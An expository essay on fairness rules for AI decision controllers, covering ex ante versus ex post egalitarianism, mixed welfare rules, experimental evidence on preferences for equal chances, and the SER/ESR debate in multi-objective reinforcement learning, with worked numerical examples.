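Myerson asked which rules make the timing of a decision harmless, rather than how a controller should treat a past toss. His two theorems concern rules that choose one list of utilities from each set of lists that a society could achieve. The sets include lotteries and allow the society to throw utility away.

Suppose the society will face problem $S$ with probability $p$ and problem $T$ otherwise. It can choose a plan now or wait to see which problem arises. Under Myerson's linearity condition, both approaches give everyone the same expected utility:

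$$F\big(pS + (1-p)T\big) = p\,F(S) + (1-p)\,F(T)$$

His first theorem is that any rule satisfying this condition and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes the result by showing that these rules are the utilitarian ones with an "egalitarian tie-breaking". Therefore, if timing never matters for a two-person rule, equality can affect its choice only when totals are tied.

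The second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that nobody expects less from an early decision than from a late one. The theorem also requires that removing options the society would have rejected doesn't change its choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet these conditions together with Pareto optimality. In the simplest case, the egalitarian rule gives everyone the same utility, set as high as possible.

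Suppose the clinic will receive one dose tomorrow, and a coin toss determines which drug it is. On heads, the drug would give Ann a benefit of 1 or Bob a benefit of 0.5. On tails, it would give Ann 0.5 or Bob 1. A utilitarian controller gives the dose to whoever benefits more, whether it decides today or tomorrow, so each patient expects 0.5. An egalitarian controller that waits until the coin has landed will draw lots at odds that give each patient an expected 1/3. If it decides today, it can promise the drug to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails, which gives each of them an expected 0.5. Both patients gain from the early decision, provided the controller keeps its promise tomorrow.

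An OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian in Myerson's sense, and deciding early under it can leave someone worse off. Suppose that on heads the controller can only give Ann a full dose, while on tails it can give Bob a full dose or split it equally between them. If it waits, it splits the dose on tails, so Ann expects 0.7 and Bob 0.2. If it decides early, it gives Bob the full dose on tails, and each expects 0.5. Bob therefore wants the controller to decide early, and Ann wants it to wait.

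Ex ante leximin makes the same choices, so it fails the concavity condition too. Myerson's egalitarian rule avoids the conflict only because it rules out gains that can't be shared. If the controller waited and the coin landed heads, the rule would require it to discard Ann's dose.

### A fair policy can depend on where it starts

Controllers often make a long series of decisions, and the same inconsistency can then arise even without chance. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, study controllers that maximise an ordered weighted average (OWA) of people's expected total rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In their three-state example, every action has only one possible result. With weights of 5/9 and 4/9, the best action in the second state depends on whether the controller started there or in the first state.

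A simpler version shows why. In the first week only Ann is ill, and she gets a dose worth 1 to her. In the second week both patients are ill, and the controller can either split a dose between them or give all of it to Bob. If the controller counts both weeks, splitting the dose gives Ann a total of 1.4 and Bob 0.4, which it values at 0.7, while treating Bob gives each of them 1, which it values at 1, so it treats Bob. If it counts only the second week, it values splitting the dose at 0.4 and treating Bob at 0.3, so it splits the dose.

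This is a problem for the usual way of planning ahead, which relies on the Bellman principle. The principle is that the remainder of an optimal policy is itself optimal from whatever state it has reached. A controller with a single reward $r$ to maximise can therefore work backwards:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best value attainable from state $s$, $a$ is an action, $P$ is the probability of each next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is below 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. The method relies on adding the value of one step to the value of the rest. This doesn't work with an OWA, because utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are worth 0.3 each, but their sum, (1, 1), is worth 1.

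Siddique and colleagues prove that from a fixed start there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided the controller may randomise. An ex ante controller therefore needs no memory if it keeps to the policy it computed at the start. A system trained once and then left unchanged is bound to its first plan, but one that replans from each new state may abandon it.

They also prove that the starting state does not matter if the controller maximises an OWA of long-run average rewards and can eventually get from any lasting state to any other. This is an attractive answer for a system that runs indefinitely, such as the road junction they simulate, because no queue there has to last forever. It does not suit a clinic, where a patient who dies cannot return to an earlier state. A long-run average also gives no weight to any limited period, so ten years in which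 Bob got nothing would not affect it.

Discounting has the opposite fault. If each week counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a dose given after a year counts for about 0.4 per cent of a dose given at the start. Weekly doses from then on would together count for only about 4 per cent of the first dose, so by then the controller could not make up for having passed Bob over in the first week.

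### Remembering who has received what

An ex post controller needs memory for a different reason. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members have different tastes. To be fair over time, it has to base its choice on whose favourite it bought in previous weeks as well as on what the shop has in stock today.

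Fan and colleagues also describe a case in which forgetting greatly reduces expected welfare. First, one of $n$ people, chosen uniformly at random, receives a utility of 1. The controller then chooses one person to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. If it leaves out the person who has already benefited, everyone ends up with 1. Otherwise one person has 2 and another has 0. A policy that depends only on the current state can't take into account who has already benefited, so it leaves out that person with probability $1/n$. Fan and colleagues measure welfare by the geometric mean, which is zero if anyone has 0, so expected welfare is $1/n$ without memory and 1 with it.

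An ex post OWA loses less. A wrong choice reduces the worst-off person's utility by 1 and raises the best-off person's by 1, so the expected value without memory is:

$$V_{\text{ex post}} = 1 - \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)(w_1 - w_n)$$

For two people and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this is 0.8. An ex ante controller would count no loss, because if it leaves someone out at random, each person expects exactly 1, and the value it assigns is already 1.

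The remedy for an ex post controller is to make the record of past utilities part of the state. Let $z$ be the list of what each person has received so far, and let $r(s,a)$ now be the list of what each person gets from an action. For a problem that ends at time $T$, without discounting, the controller can then work backwards again:

$$V_t(s,z) = \max_a E\big[V_{t+1}\big(s',\,z + r(s,a)\big)\big], \qquad V_T(s,z) = W(z)$$

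The welfare function applies only once, to the final totals, and every earlier step takes an expectation. Suppose the assistant buys dessert for Ann and Bob once a week for two weeks, and each person gets 1 in a week when it buys their favourite. If it bought Ann's in the first week, the totals so far, $z$, are (1, 0). Buying hers again would lead to (2, 0), which is worth 0.6, while buying Bob's would lead to (1, 1), which is worth 1, so the assistant buys Bob's. If $z$ were (0, 1), it would buy Ann's. A plan made at the start already includes both responses, so the assistant has no reason to change it later.

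The same record doesn't stop an ex ante controller from tossing again, because $z$ is still (0, 0) after Ann has won the toss but before she has received the dose. That controller would need a record of people's chances as well as their utilities.

Keeping the record makes the problem larger. If the assistant buys one of five people's favourites each week for a year, there are 367,290 possible sets of totals, and it needs a plan for each. Finding the best policy exactly is often impractical, so Fan and colleagues use an algorithm that adds what each person has received to an estimate of what they will receive later, then chooses the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The estimates assume that later choices will ignore the past, so the algorithm may not find the best policy.

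In one simulation, a taxi has to serve several routes fairly. Without a record, it can do this only by driving a long loop that covers every route in turn. If it keeps a record, it can serve the same route several times and then switch to whichever has fallen behind.

The record of utilities needs a starting date too. A controller installed today would begin with zero for everyone, although Bob may have been ill for years. Fleurbaey suggests comparing whole lives, so an ex post controller's record would naturally start at each person's birth. The information this requires is at least a matter of fact, but past chances are harder to establish. Bob's medical file will probably show that he went without treatment last year, but not whether he lost a fair draw for it.

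## Can one rule weigh both prospects and outcomes?

Shared fate seems better than the coin flip because it never leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. The coin flip seems better than the sure gift because it gives Bob a chance. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, 1997) looks for a rule that respects both judgements.

Neither a purely ex ante rule nor a purely ex post rule weighs both prospects and outcomes. Ex ante rules rank shared fate equal to the coin flip, and ex post rules that treat people alike rank the coin flip equal to the sure gift. Pooling all the utilities into one list doesn't help, because each of the three options produces a list of two ones and two zeros.

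Gilboa and colleagues' solution is to average the two pure values. They used the Gini index, which for two people amounts to an OWA with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the method works for any OWA. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the ex ante value, the mixed value is:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda\,V_{\text{ex ante}} + (1-\lambda)\,V_{\text{ex post}}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

With weights of 0.7 on the worse-off person and 0.3 on the better-off one, the four options score as follows.

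| Option | Ex ante | Ex post | Mixed | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Mixed, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.2λ | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Safe split | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sure gift | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, shared fate ranks above the coin flip, and the coin flip ranks above the sure gift. The rank of the safe split depends on $\lambda$, so the controller halves the dose if $\lambda$ is below 1/2 and draws lots if it is above. A controller's builders could find their $\lambda$ by working backwards from such a choice. If they think a certain 0.35 for each patient is exactly as good as the coin flip, then $0.3 + 0.2\lambda = 0.35$, so $\lambda$ is 0.25.

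Leximin doesn't assign options a numerical value that could be averaged, but a controller can combine its ex ante and ex post versions by taking a weighted average of two lists: the sorted expected utilities and the expected order statistics. The coin flip then gives $(0.5\lambda,\ 1 - 0.5\lambda)$. Leximin ranks this above the sure gift's (0, 1) and below shared fate's (0.5, 0.5). It ranks the coin flip above the safe split only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.8.

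Someone who dislikes choosing a weight might look for a rule that gives the same answer in either order of calculation. Hayashi and Lombardi report that only utilitarianism meets this requirement. They conclude that an egalitarian has to choose one approach and keep as many of the other's merits as possible.

### Why the value might have to lie in between

Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, derive mixed rules from five axioms:

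- Society has a complete, consistent and continuous ranking of the options.
- An option that gives everyone more in every state is better.
- If one option's distribution is at least as good as another's in every state, and every person's prospect is at least as good too, the option is at least as good overall. If it is also better in some state or for some person, it is better overall.
- Suppose each person's utility is a fixed personal factor multiplied by a factor that depends only on the state, so that Ann might always have twice as much as Bob. If two options have the same personal factors, the one with the better gamble over state factors is at least as good.
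- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

They prove that any ranking with these properties gives each option a value strictly between its ex ante and ex post values when those differ, and equal to both when they are the same.

The coin flip shows how the third axiom produces this result. A certain 0.5 for each person gives Ann and Bob the same prospects as the coin flip but a better distribution on both heads and tails, so it must be better than the coin flip. Under the 0.7 and 0.3 weights, (1, 0) is as good as (0.3, 0.3), so the coin flip and a certain 0.3 for each person are equally good in each state. But the coin flip gives both people better prospects, so it must be better than the certain 0.3. Its value is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5. For other options, the proof constructs two comparison options of the kind in the fourth axiom, one worth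 the original option's ex ante value and the other its ex post value.

A defender of either pure rule would reject the last sentence of the third axiom. Both rules imply that one option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every state and for every person. But an ex ante egalitarian thinks a better distribution in each state adds nothing when nobody's prospects improve, and so ranks the coin flip equal to a certain 0.5. An ex post egalitarian thinks better prospects add nothing when no outcome is better, and so ranks it equal to a certain 0.3. The axiom assumes that both kinds of improvement count, so the theorem is unlikely to persuade either of them. It is more useful to someone who already accepts both judgements about the three options and wants to know what else follows.

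The fifth axiom is also open to doubt. Gajdos and Maurin acknowledge that it is a problem when people need a minimum income to survive, since halving everyone's income could then matter more for some distributions than for others. They can replace the axiom with the condition that adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the ranking, and the values still have to lie in between.

The theorem allows the weight $\lambda$ to differ from one option to another, so an option's two pure values only set bounds on its mixed value. These bounds alone settle a choice only when the options' ranges don't overlap. They rank shared fate above the coin flip, and the coin flip above the sure gift, provided society evaluates each person's risks by expected utility. They don't settle the choice between the coin flip and the safe split, because the safe split's value of 0.4 lies inside the coin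 flip's range.

Two stronger conditions together allow at most two weights, one for options with a higher ex ante value and one for options with a higher ex post value. The first condition is that an option is at least as good as another if its ex ante and ex post values are both at least as high. The second is the condition about adding the same amount to every utility. An OWA's ex ante value is never lower than its ex post value, so a controller that uses an OWA has a single $\lambda$. A further axiom, which treats gains in prospects and equally valuable gains in outcomes as interchangeable, makes $\lambda$ exactly 1/2, so the coin flip and the safe split are equally good.

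### A penalty for opposite fates

A mixed rule amounts to an ex ante rule with a penalty. For two people, let $d$ be the difference between Ann's utility and Bob's. The formula for the gap between the two pure values then gives:

$$V_\lambda = V_{\text{ex ante}} - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}\,\Big(E|d| - \big|E[d]\big|\Big)$$

The penalty is positive only if Ann and Bob might change places. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, also start from a generalised Gini function of people's expected utilities, but they add a quadratic term, controlled by one extra parameter, for the correlation between people's fortunes. Their measure can rank both shared fate and a certain 0.5 for each person above the coin flip, and the coin flip above the sure gift.

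A simple stand-in for their term is a penalty of $\kappa$ times the variance of $d$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \operatorname{Var}(u_{\text{Ann}}) + \operatorname{Var}(u_{\text{Bob}}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(u_{\text{Ann}}, u_{\text{Bob}})$$

The covariance is positive when Ann and Bob tend to do well together, which lowers the penalty. The variance of $d$ is 0 for shared fate and 1 for the coin flip. With $\kappa = 0.15$, shared fate scores 0.5, the coin flip 0.35 and the sure gift 0.3, the order Gilboa and colleagues wanted.

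This simple penalty has two disadvantages compared with a mixed rule. Doubling every utility quadruples the penalty, so the coin flip drops to 0.4 while the sure gift rises to 0.6, and the order reverses. The penalty also applies when the same person is always worse off. If Bob always has 0 and Ann has either 1 or 3, the variance of $d$ is 1, even though Bob's average shortfall is the same as if Ann always had 2. A mixed rule has no penalty in that case.

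### Does mixing combine the faults of both rules?

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, object that mixed rules typically violate both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. In the choice between the coin flip and the safe split, a mixed rule violates only one of them, unless $\lambda$ is exactly 1/2. If $\lambda$ is higher, the controller flips the coin, which violates statewise dominance because the safe split is better whichever way the coin lands. If $\lambda$ is lower, the controller splits the dose, which violates ex ante Pareto because both patients expect more from the coin flip.

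But the objection is correct once the size of the equal share varies. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the coin flip is worth 0.4. The controller therefore chooses the coin flip over a certain 0.35 for each patient, which violates dominance, and chooses a certain 0.45 for each over the coin flip, which violates Pareto. Every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 produces both kinds of violation.

But the mixed controller's violations are smaller. A pure ex post controller would give up almost 0.2 in each person's expected utility to avoid the coin flip, and a pure ex ante controller would accept a result almost 0.2 worse in every state to get the coin flip. With $\lambda = 0.5$, neither loss can reach 0.1. This is an advantage for someone who weighs Pareto and dominance against each other, but it doesn't help someone who regards either as a requirement. A mixed controller can reject something Ann and Bob would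 both prefer, which a pure ex ante controller never does, and it can choose something that is worse however things turn out, which a pure ex post controller never does.

Fleurbaey and colleagues also object that mixed rules let people who are unaffected by a choice determine what the others get. In a trade policy example from Gajdos and Maurin, workers in two equally large sectors each earn \$1,000 a month without trade. With trade, workers in sector A still earn \$1,000, but those in sector B earn \$1,500 if foreign demand rises and \$600 if it falls. If both are equally likely and wages are treated as utilities, trade has an ex ante value of 1,015 and an ex post value of 935, compared with 1,000 without trade. A mixed controller allows trade only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.81, although B's workers expect to gain and nothing changes for A's. If A's workers earned \$2,000 instead, trade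 would be worth 1,335 under both pure rules, against 1,300 without it, so the controller would allow it at any $\lambda$.

A positive weight on prospects doesn't guarantee Bob a chance. When the last dose would help Bob half as much as Ann, an ex ante OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives Ann a one-in-three chance of it. A mixed controller with the same weights does this only if $\lambda$ is above 0.75. Below that, it treats Ann for certain. Finding the best lottery is no harder under the mixed rule than under the ex ante one, because the ex post value is linear in the odds and the controller can add it to the linear programme as one more term.

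A mixed controller would toss again after Ann wins the toss, because giving her the dose is worth 0.3 and a new toss is worth $0.3 + 0.2\lambda$, which is more for any positive $\lambda$. Like an ex ante controller, it therefore has to be bound by its draws.

### Letting an outcome depend on people's chances

Fleurbaey and colleagues propose to put fairness into the value of each outcome, rather than average two rules at the end. A person's situation in a state then depends on what they get in that state and on what they could expect beforehand. In the version they work out, it is a blend of the two:

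$$\tilde u_i(s) = \lambda\,E[u_i] + (1-\lambda)\,u_i(s)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, Bob's situation has a value of 0.25 if he loses the coin flip, because he had an even chance of winning, and 0 under the sure gift. Ann's has a value of 0.75 if she wins the flip. Dominance now compares these blended values. On heads, the coin flip gives (0.75, 0.25) instead of (1, 0), so a controller can prefer it to the safe split without choosing something worse in every state.

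One of their rules takes the geometric mean of the blended values in each state and then the expectation. It first adds a constant $\gamma$ to each value, because the method works only with positive numbers. Subtracting $\gamma$ at the end returns the result to the scale of the utilities:

$$V = \sum_s p(s)\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde u_i(s) + \gamma\big)\Big)^{1/n} - \gamma$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, shared fate scores 0.5, the coin flip about 0.445, the safe split 0.4 and the sure gift about 0.23. If everyone faces the same gamble, the rule follows their expected utilities. If someone has the same certain utility under both options, that person's utility doesn't affect the choice, which avoids the problem with sector A's wages.

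The rule still violates ex ante Pareto, since it ranks a certain 0.46 for each person above the coin flip. It also treats a gamble differently depending on who shares it. Suppose Ann can have either a certain 0.48 or an even chance of 1 or 0, while Bob's utility is fixed. The controller refuses her the gamble because it values it the same as a certain 0.47 for her. If Bob had the same options and always got the same result as Ann, the controller would allow the gamble, because each person would expect 0.5 rather than 0.48.

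Fleurbaey and colleagues show that, once this inconsistency is removed, their other axioms require the controller to add up a value for each person in each state. If it also follows people's expected utilities whenever everyone shares the same fate, the sum depends only on expected utilities, and the controller ignores realised inequality. They describe the general outlook as negative. Their geometric rule also fails when a blended value is too low for $\gamma$ to make it positive, so it doesn't suit a clinic where some results could be far worse than anyone planned for.

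The proposal still improves on simple averaging, because it explains why losing a fair draw is better than being passed over and can obey dominance once the outcome includes that difference. Like Broome's approach, it redescribes outcomes, but it also specifies how much a chance counts. Someone who thinks that a lost chance is worth nothing to the loser will reject both approaches.

### Do people care about both?

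Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, tested whether people compare chances or results when they share money with a stranger. They paired 152 students at the University of Maryland, and one student in each pair divided 100 tokens in each of six tasks. Each token was worth 10 cents, and one randomly selected task determined the payment. In five of the tasks, giving away a token moved the same expected amount to the recipient, but the risk differed.

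| Task | Decider receives | Recipient receives | Average tokens given | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | Tokens kept | Tokens given | 21.08 | 50% |
| Large prize for recipient | Tokens kept | A chance of 100 | 15.57 | 49% |
| Small prize for recipient | Tokens kept | A chance of 50 | 15.44 | 39% |
| One winner | A chance of 100 | The remaining chance of 100 | 18.24 | 57% |
| Separate draws | A chance of 100 | A separate chance of 100 | 16.30 | 54% |

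Brock and colleagues concluded that a combination of concern for expected payoffs and concern for results may describe behaviour best. When only one person could win, 33 of the 76 deciders gave up some of their own chance, which someone who compares only results and slightly prefers to win has no reason to do. Someone who compares only expected payoffs should give the same amount in all five tasks, but deciders gave about 5.5 fewer tokens when the recipient's payoff was risky and their own was not.

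The evidence against a pure ex post view is stronger than the evidence against a pure ex ante one. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on Brock and colleagues' experiment, point out that the most relevant tasks did not differ significantly, and that the argument assumes people are risk-neutral. A decider who thinks the recipient dislikes risk may give less because a lottery ticket does the recipient less good. Brock and colleagues' own results are hard to reconcile with a concern for equal outcomes. With the small prize, the recipient can't end up far ahead of a decider who gives half or less, so that concern should have led to more giving than with the large prize, but the average among those who gave something was lower, at about 26 tokens instead of 30.

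Working independently of this experiment, Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gave axioms for a mixed model of a person who is partly self-interested. For two people, the decider's utility from certain payoffs is:

$$U(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \alpha\max(x_2 - x_1,\,0) - \beta\max(x_1 - x_2,\,0)$$

Here $x_1$ is the decider's own payoff, $\alpha$ measures envy and $\beta$ measures guilt. The value of a lottery is $\delta$ times the utility of the expected payoffs plus $1-\delta$ times the expected utility of the actual payoffs. Like Gajdos and Maurin, Saito assumes that one lottery is at least as good as another if it does at least as well by both measures. He leaves out the strict version of this axiom because it would exclude people who care only about chances or only about results.

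If envy is stronger than guilt, the model predicts that someone with one indivisible prize will share the chance equally when:

$$\delta \ge \frac{1+\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Below that threshold, the person keeps the whole chance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the threshold is 2/3. This fits an experiment by Philipp Kircher, Sandra Ludwig and Alvaro Sandroni, which Saito cites. They offered 60 people a choice between keeping one euro, giving it to the Red Cross, and letting an even lottery decide, and a quarter chose the lottery. But in Brock and colleagues' one-winner task, where people could choose any odds, only 12 of the 33 who gave something gave exactly half. The simple weighted average therefore predicts that some people will share, but it doesn't predict how much they will share.

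Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, measured the two concerns separately, with many more choices per person. In 50 choices, a partner always received the same payoff as the participant, as in shared fate. In another 50, the partner received what the participant would have received in the other state, as in the coin flip. The participant's own risks were identical in both sets, but people chose the safe option over 50 per cent more often when the results would be unequal. In 28 further choices about how to divide the chances of two fixed outcomes, 50 to 60 per cent of participants consistently tried to make the chances fairer.

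Concern for equal chances and concern for equal outcomes both affect behaviour, but a weighted average of the two may not describe how. In Saito's model, people who care more about equal chances should also tolerate more risk, but Feldman and López Vargas found no evidence of this. Their model, which separates concern for equal chances from risk tolerance, predicted choices under risk better.

In *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024) had participants in rural Uganda choose lotteries for themselves and a partner. The social consequences affected the choices of about three quarters of them. This doesn't show that those participants wanted equality, since some people may take more risks if they expect others to celebrate their success.

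All these decision-makers had their own money at stake, unlike an AI controller. *Preference for Equality of Opportunity vs Equality of Outcomes* describes experiments in which people acted as policymakers, and their choices determined only what others received. When nothing was uncertain, almost all would accept a lower total to make payoffs equal. Under uncertainty, most would accept a lower total to equalise chances, but once chances were equal, most would not do so to equalise results. This is close to a pure ex ante view, with $\lambda$ at or near 1.

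Using such findings to set $\lambda$ would be risky even if people agreed. Andreoni and colleagues found that many participants equalised overall chances at first, then abandoned that aim when they could revise their choice. The weight a controller learned would therefore depend on when its builders asked people.

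## What do learning systems optimise, and what does each choice cost?

Researchers who train fair controllers rarely mix the two rules. They usually pick one, and multi-objective reinforcement learning has its own names for the choice. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the multi-objective version, each action earns a list of rewards, which can hold one number for each person. By the end of a run, these have added up to a list of returns, $G = (G_1, \dots, G_n)$. To compare policies, the system scalarises the returns, which means applying a welfare function $W$ to them. Researchers call the ex ante rule "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and the ex post rule "expected scalarised returns" (ESR):

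$$\text{SER} = W\big(E[G]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = E\big[W(G)\big]$$

### One run or many

The field's usual test is whether people are affected by one run of the policy or by many. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, write that SER makes sense for a repeated decision but does not optimise welfare on any particular run. If a taxi serves the same streets every day, someone who waits a long time on Monday may wait less on Tuesday, so average service describes that person's situation fairly well. But if a single run decides who gets a kidney, each patient either gets one or doesn't, and the average describes neither result.

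The test has to be applied to people rather than policies, because a clinic may run the same policy thousands of times, but a patient who comes once gets only one outcome from it.

It also matters whether a good run makes up for a bad one. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, argue for ESR with the example of power plants that supply a city's districts. Every district needs enough power every day, not just on average, because extra power on Tuesday does nothing for a household that had no heating on Monday. This is a reason to use ESR even over thousands of days, when the usual test would recommend SER.

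### A policy that is fair only on average

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues trained systems to maximise an OWA of users' expected returns, which is SER. They required a fair policy to meet three conditions: no other policy is better for someone and worse for nobody, the policy treats identical users alike, and a transfer that narrows the gap between a better-off user and a worse-off one counts as an improvement. An OWA with positive, strictly falling weights meets all three. But the conditions apply equally well to expected and realised utilities, so they give no reason to prefer SER over ESR.

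SER has a practical advantage in training because the OWA is an ordinary weighted sum as long as the order of people's expected returns stays the same. If Ann currently expects 5 and Bob 3, the system can weight each extra unit for Bob by 0.7 and each one for Ann by 0.3, then swap the weights if Bob overtakes her. Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to this objective.

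Fan and colleagues rejected SER in 2023, using an example that closely resembles the choice between the coin flip and the safe split. One policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) at even odds. Another gives each user slightly less than 0.5 for certain. Fan and colleagues measure welfare by the geometric mean of the users' returns, also called Nash welfare. The random policy scores 0.5 under SER and so ranks first, but it scores 0 under ESR because one user gets nothing either way. Fan and colleagues chose ESR to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run.

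The example is persuasive partly because equality requires giving up so little utility in it. With the geometric mean, ESR would also prefer a certain 0.01 for each user to the random policy, and few people would want a controller to give up that much utility for equality. An ESR controller that uses an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would prefer the certain outcome only if it gave each user more than 0.3.

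Fan and colleagues also describe a delivery company whose AI maximises completed deliveries and neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the reward for serving those locations, the system neglects other locations instead. This example is a good argument against fixed weights, but SER with an OWA also avoids them.

### The disagreement in 2026

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* defends SER. It deals with a policy that developers have already trained to maximise total reward and now want to make fairer without retraining it. The method leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small network, QFair, which estimates how much each action will contribute to welfare. The combined system then makes actions with high estimates more likely:

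$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,R,a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the original probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ lists what everyone has received so far, and $Q$ is QFair's estimate. A smaller $\beta$ gives fairness more influence.

The paper objects to expected welfare because the welfare function is not linear. Nonlinearity explains why SER and ESR differ, but it doesn't show which of them is fair.

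The method also works towards ESR rather than SER. At each step, QFair's training reward is the change in the welfare of the totals so far:

$$\tilde r = W(R + r) - W(R)$$

Over a whole run, these changes add up to the welfare of the final totals minus a constant. Their expected sum is therefore $E[W(G)]$ minus the same constant, which is ESR, although the paper treats it as equivalent to SER. In the coin-flip example, the OWA rises from 0 to 0.3 whichever way the coin lands, so QFair would learn a value of 0.3 for the flip, while its SER value is 0.5. The method can still work despite this mistake, because an OWA's ESR value never exceeds its SER value, so a policy with high ESR also has high SER. But a system trained this way would reject some lotteries that it should choose under the paper's stated objective.

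The researchers tested the method in simulations. In one, the system manages sea otters and the abalone they eat, and the returns are the two species' population densities. The adjusted policies produced the most equal populations and the largest minimum population, while their total reward remained competitive. In another, the system harvests four crops, and the returns are the rewards from each crop. The researchers compared the original and adjusted policies with policies trained for fairness from the start using Siddique and colleagues' method.

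| Algorithm | Original policy: total (worst crop) | Adjusted by QFair: total (worst crop) | Trained for fairness: total (worst crop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 804 (0.03) | 483 (52.12) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 695 (0.02) | 614 (0.00) |
| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 639 (0.22) | 619 (0.05) |

QFair increased the total every time, but the worst crop still produced almost nothing, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of these adjusted policies as fair as well as efficient. Only PPO trained for fairness from the start raised the worst crop's output much, and its total was 31 per cent lower than the original policy's. The same kind of training with A2C did not raise the worst crop's output. In this simulation, whether the system learned a fair policy at all mattered more than which criterion its designers intended.

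Chouaki and colleagues argue the opposite. They compare a policy that gives two objectives a return of 1 each with one that is equally likely to give, for example, (0, 2) or (2, 0.2), and measure welfare by the product of the returns. SER ranks the gamble higher (1 × 1.1 = 1.1 against 1), while ESR ranks the certain result higher (1 against 0.2), and they consider ESR's ranking fairer. If the objectives are people, however, the gamble lowers nobody's expected return and raises one person's, so choosing by ESR means rejecting an improvement in prospects. Chouaki and colleagues add that SER would still rank the gamble higher if it took past returns into account and the first person had nothing so far while the second had 1.

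In their other example, two agents serve the same two objectives. If both agents choose action b, the returns are (5, 5). If only one chooses b, the returns are (11, 0) or (0, 11), depending on which agent it is, and if neither does, they are (1, 1). An even mixture of the two unequal results gives each objective an expected 5.5, so SER ranks it above (5, 5), while ESR does not. But the agents can produce this mixture only if they base their choices on a shared coin flip. If they choose independently, each with the same probability of choosing b, each objective can expect at most 5.05, so most of the gain over (5, 5) under SER disappears.

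ESR creates a different difficulty for teams because it requires a record of past returns, and an agent may have a record only of its own deliveries. Chouaki and colleagues' algorithm, Dec-EUPG, gives each agent the team's totals and adjusts the agent's behaviour according to the welfare of the final totals. In another version, agents within range of one another exchange information about what they have collected, and each estimates the team's totals. This version worked somewhat less well than giving agents the true totals, but better than ignoring past returns.

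In one test, three agents served nine households of three types. Serving three of each type gives a product of 27, and the next best result, (4, 3, 2), gives 24. The trained agents averaged about 25, and Chouaki and colleagues conclude that their policies must be fair. An average of 25 only requires at least a third of runs to be equal, though the true share is probably much higher because discounting lowers every score. The test measures fairness between types of household, so the policies could still neglect the same household of each type every time. Chouaki and colleagues report that their results also hold for OWAs with decreasing weights, but that the algorithm can handle only a few agents and objectives.

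### Why ESR is harder to compute

A controller that uses SER can plan by deciding how often to take each action in each state. Everyone's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so maximising a concave welfare function is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. For an OWA, the problem is a linear programme. Fan and colleagues note that the best policy for the geometric mean of expected returns can also be computed efficiently, provided the policy may randomise.

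They prove that no such method exists for ESR with the geometric mean, assuming that P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe. The problem is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution beyond a certain accuracy. The proof turns the division of indivisible items into a reinforcement learning problem. Each state presents one item, and each action gives that item to one person. A policy that came close enough to the best ESR value would also give a nearly optimal division of the items, which other researchers had already proved is hard to find. The reinforcement learning problem is deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from chance.

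The problem is easy under SER because every item can be treated as divisible. If a lottery gives Ann and Bob each an even chance of an item, their expected utilities are the same as if the controller had cut it in half. Under ESR, the controller has to account for one of them getting the whole item.

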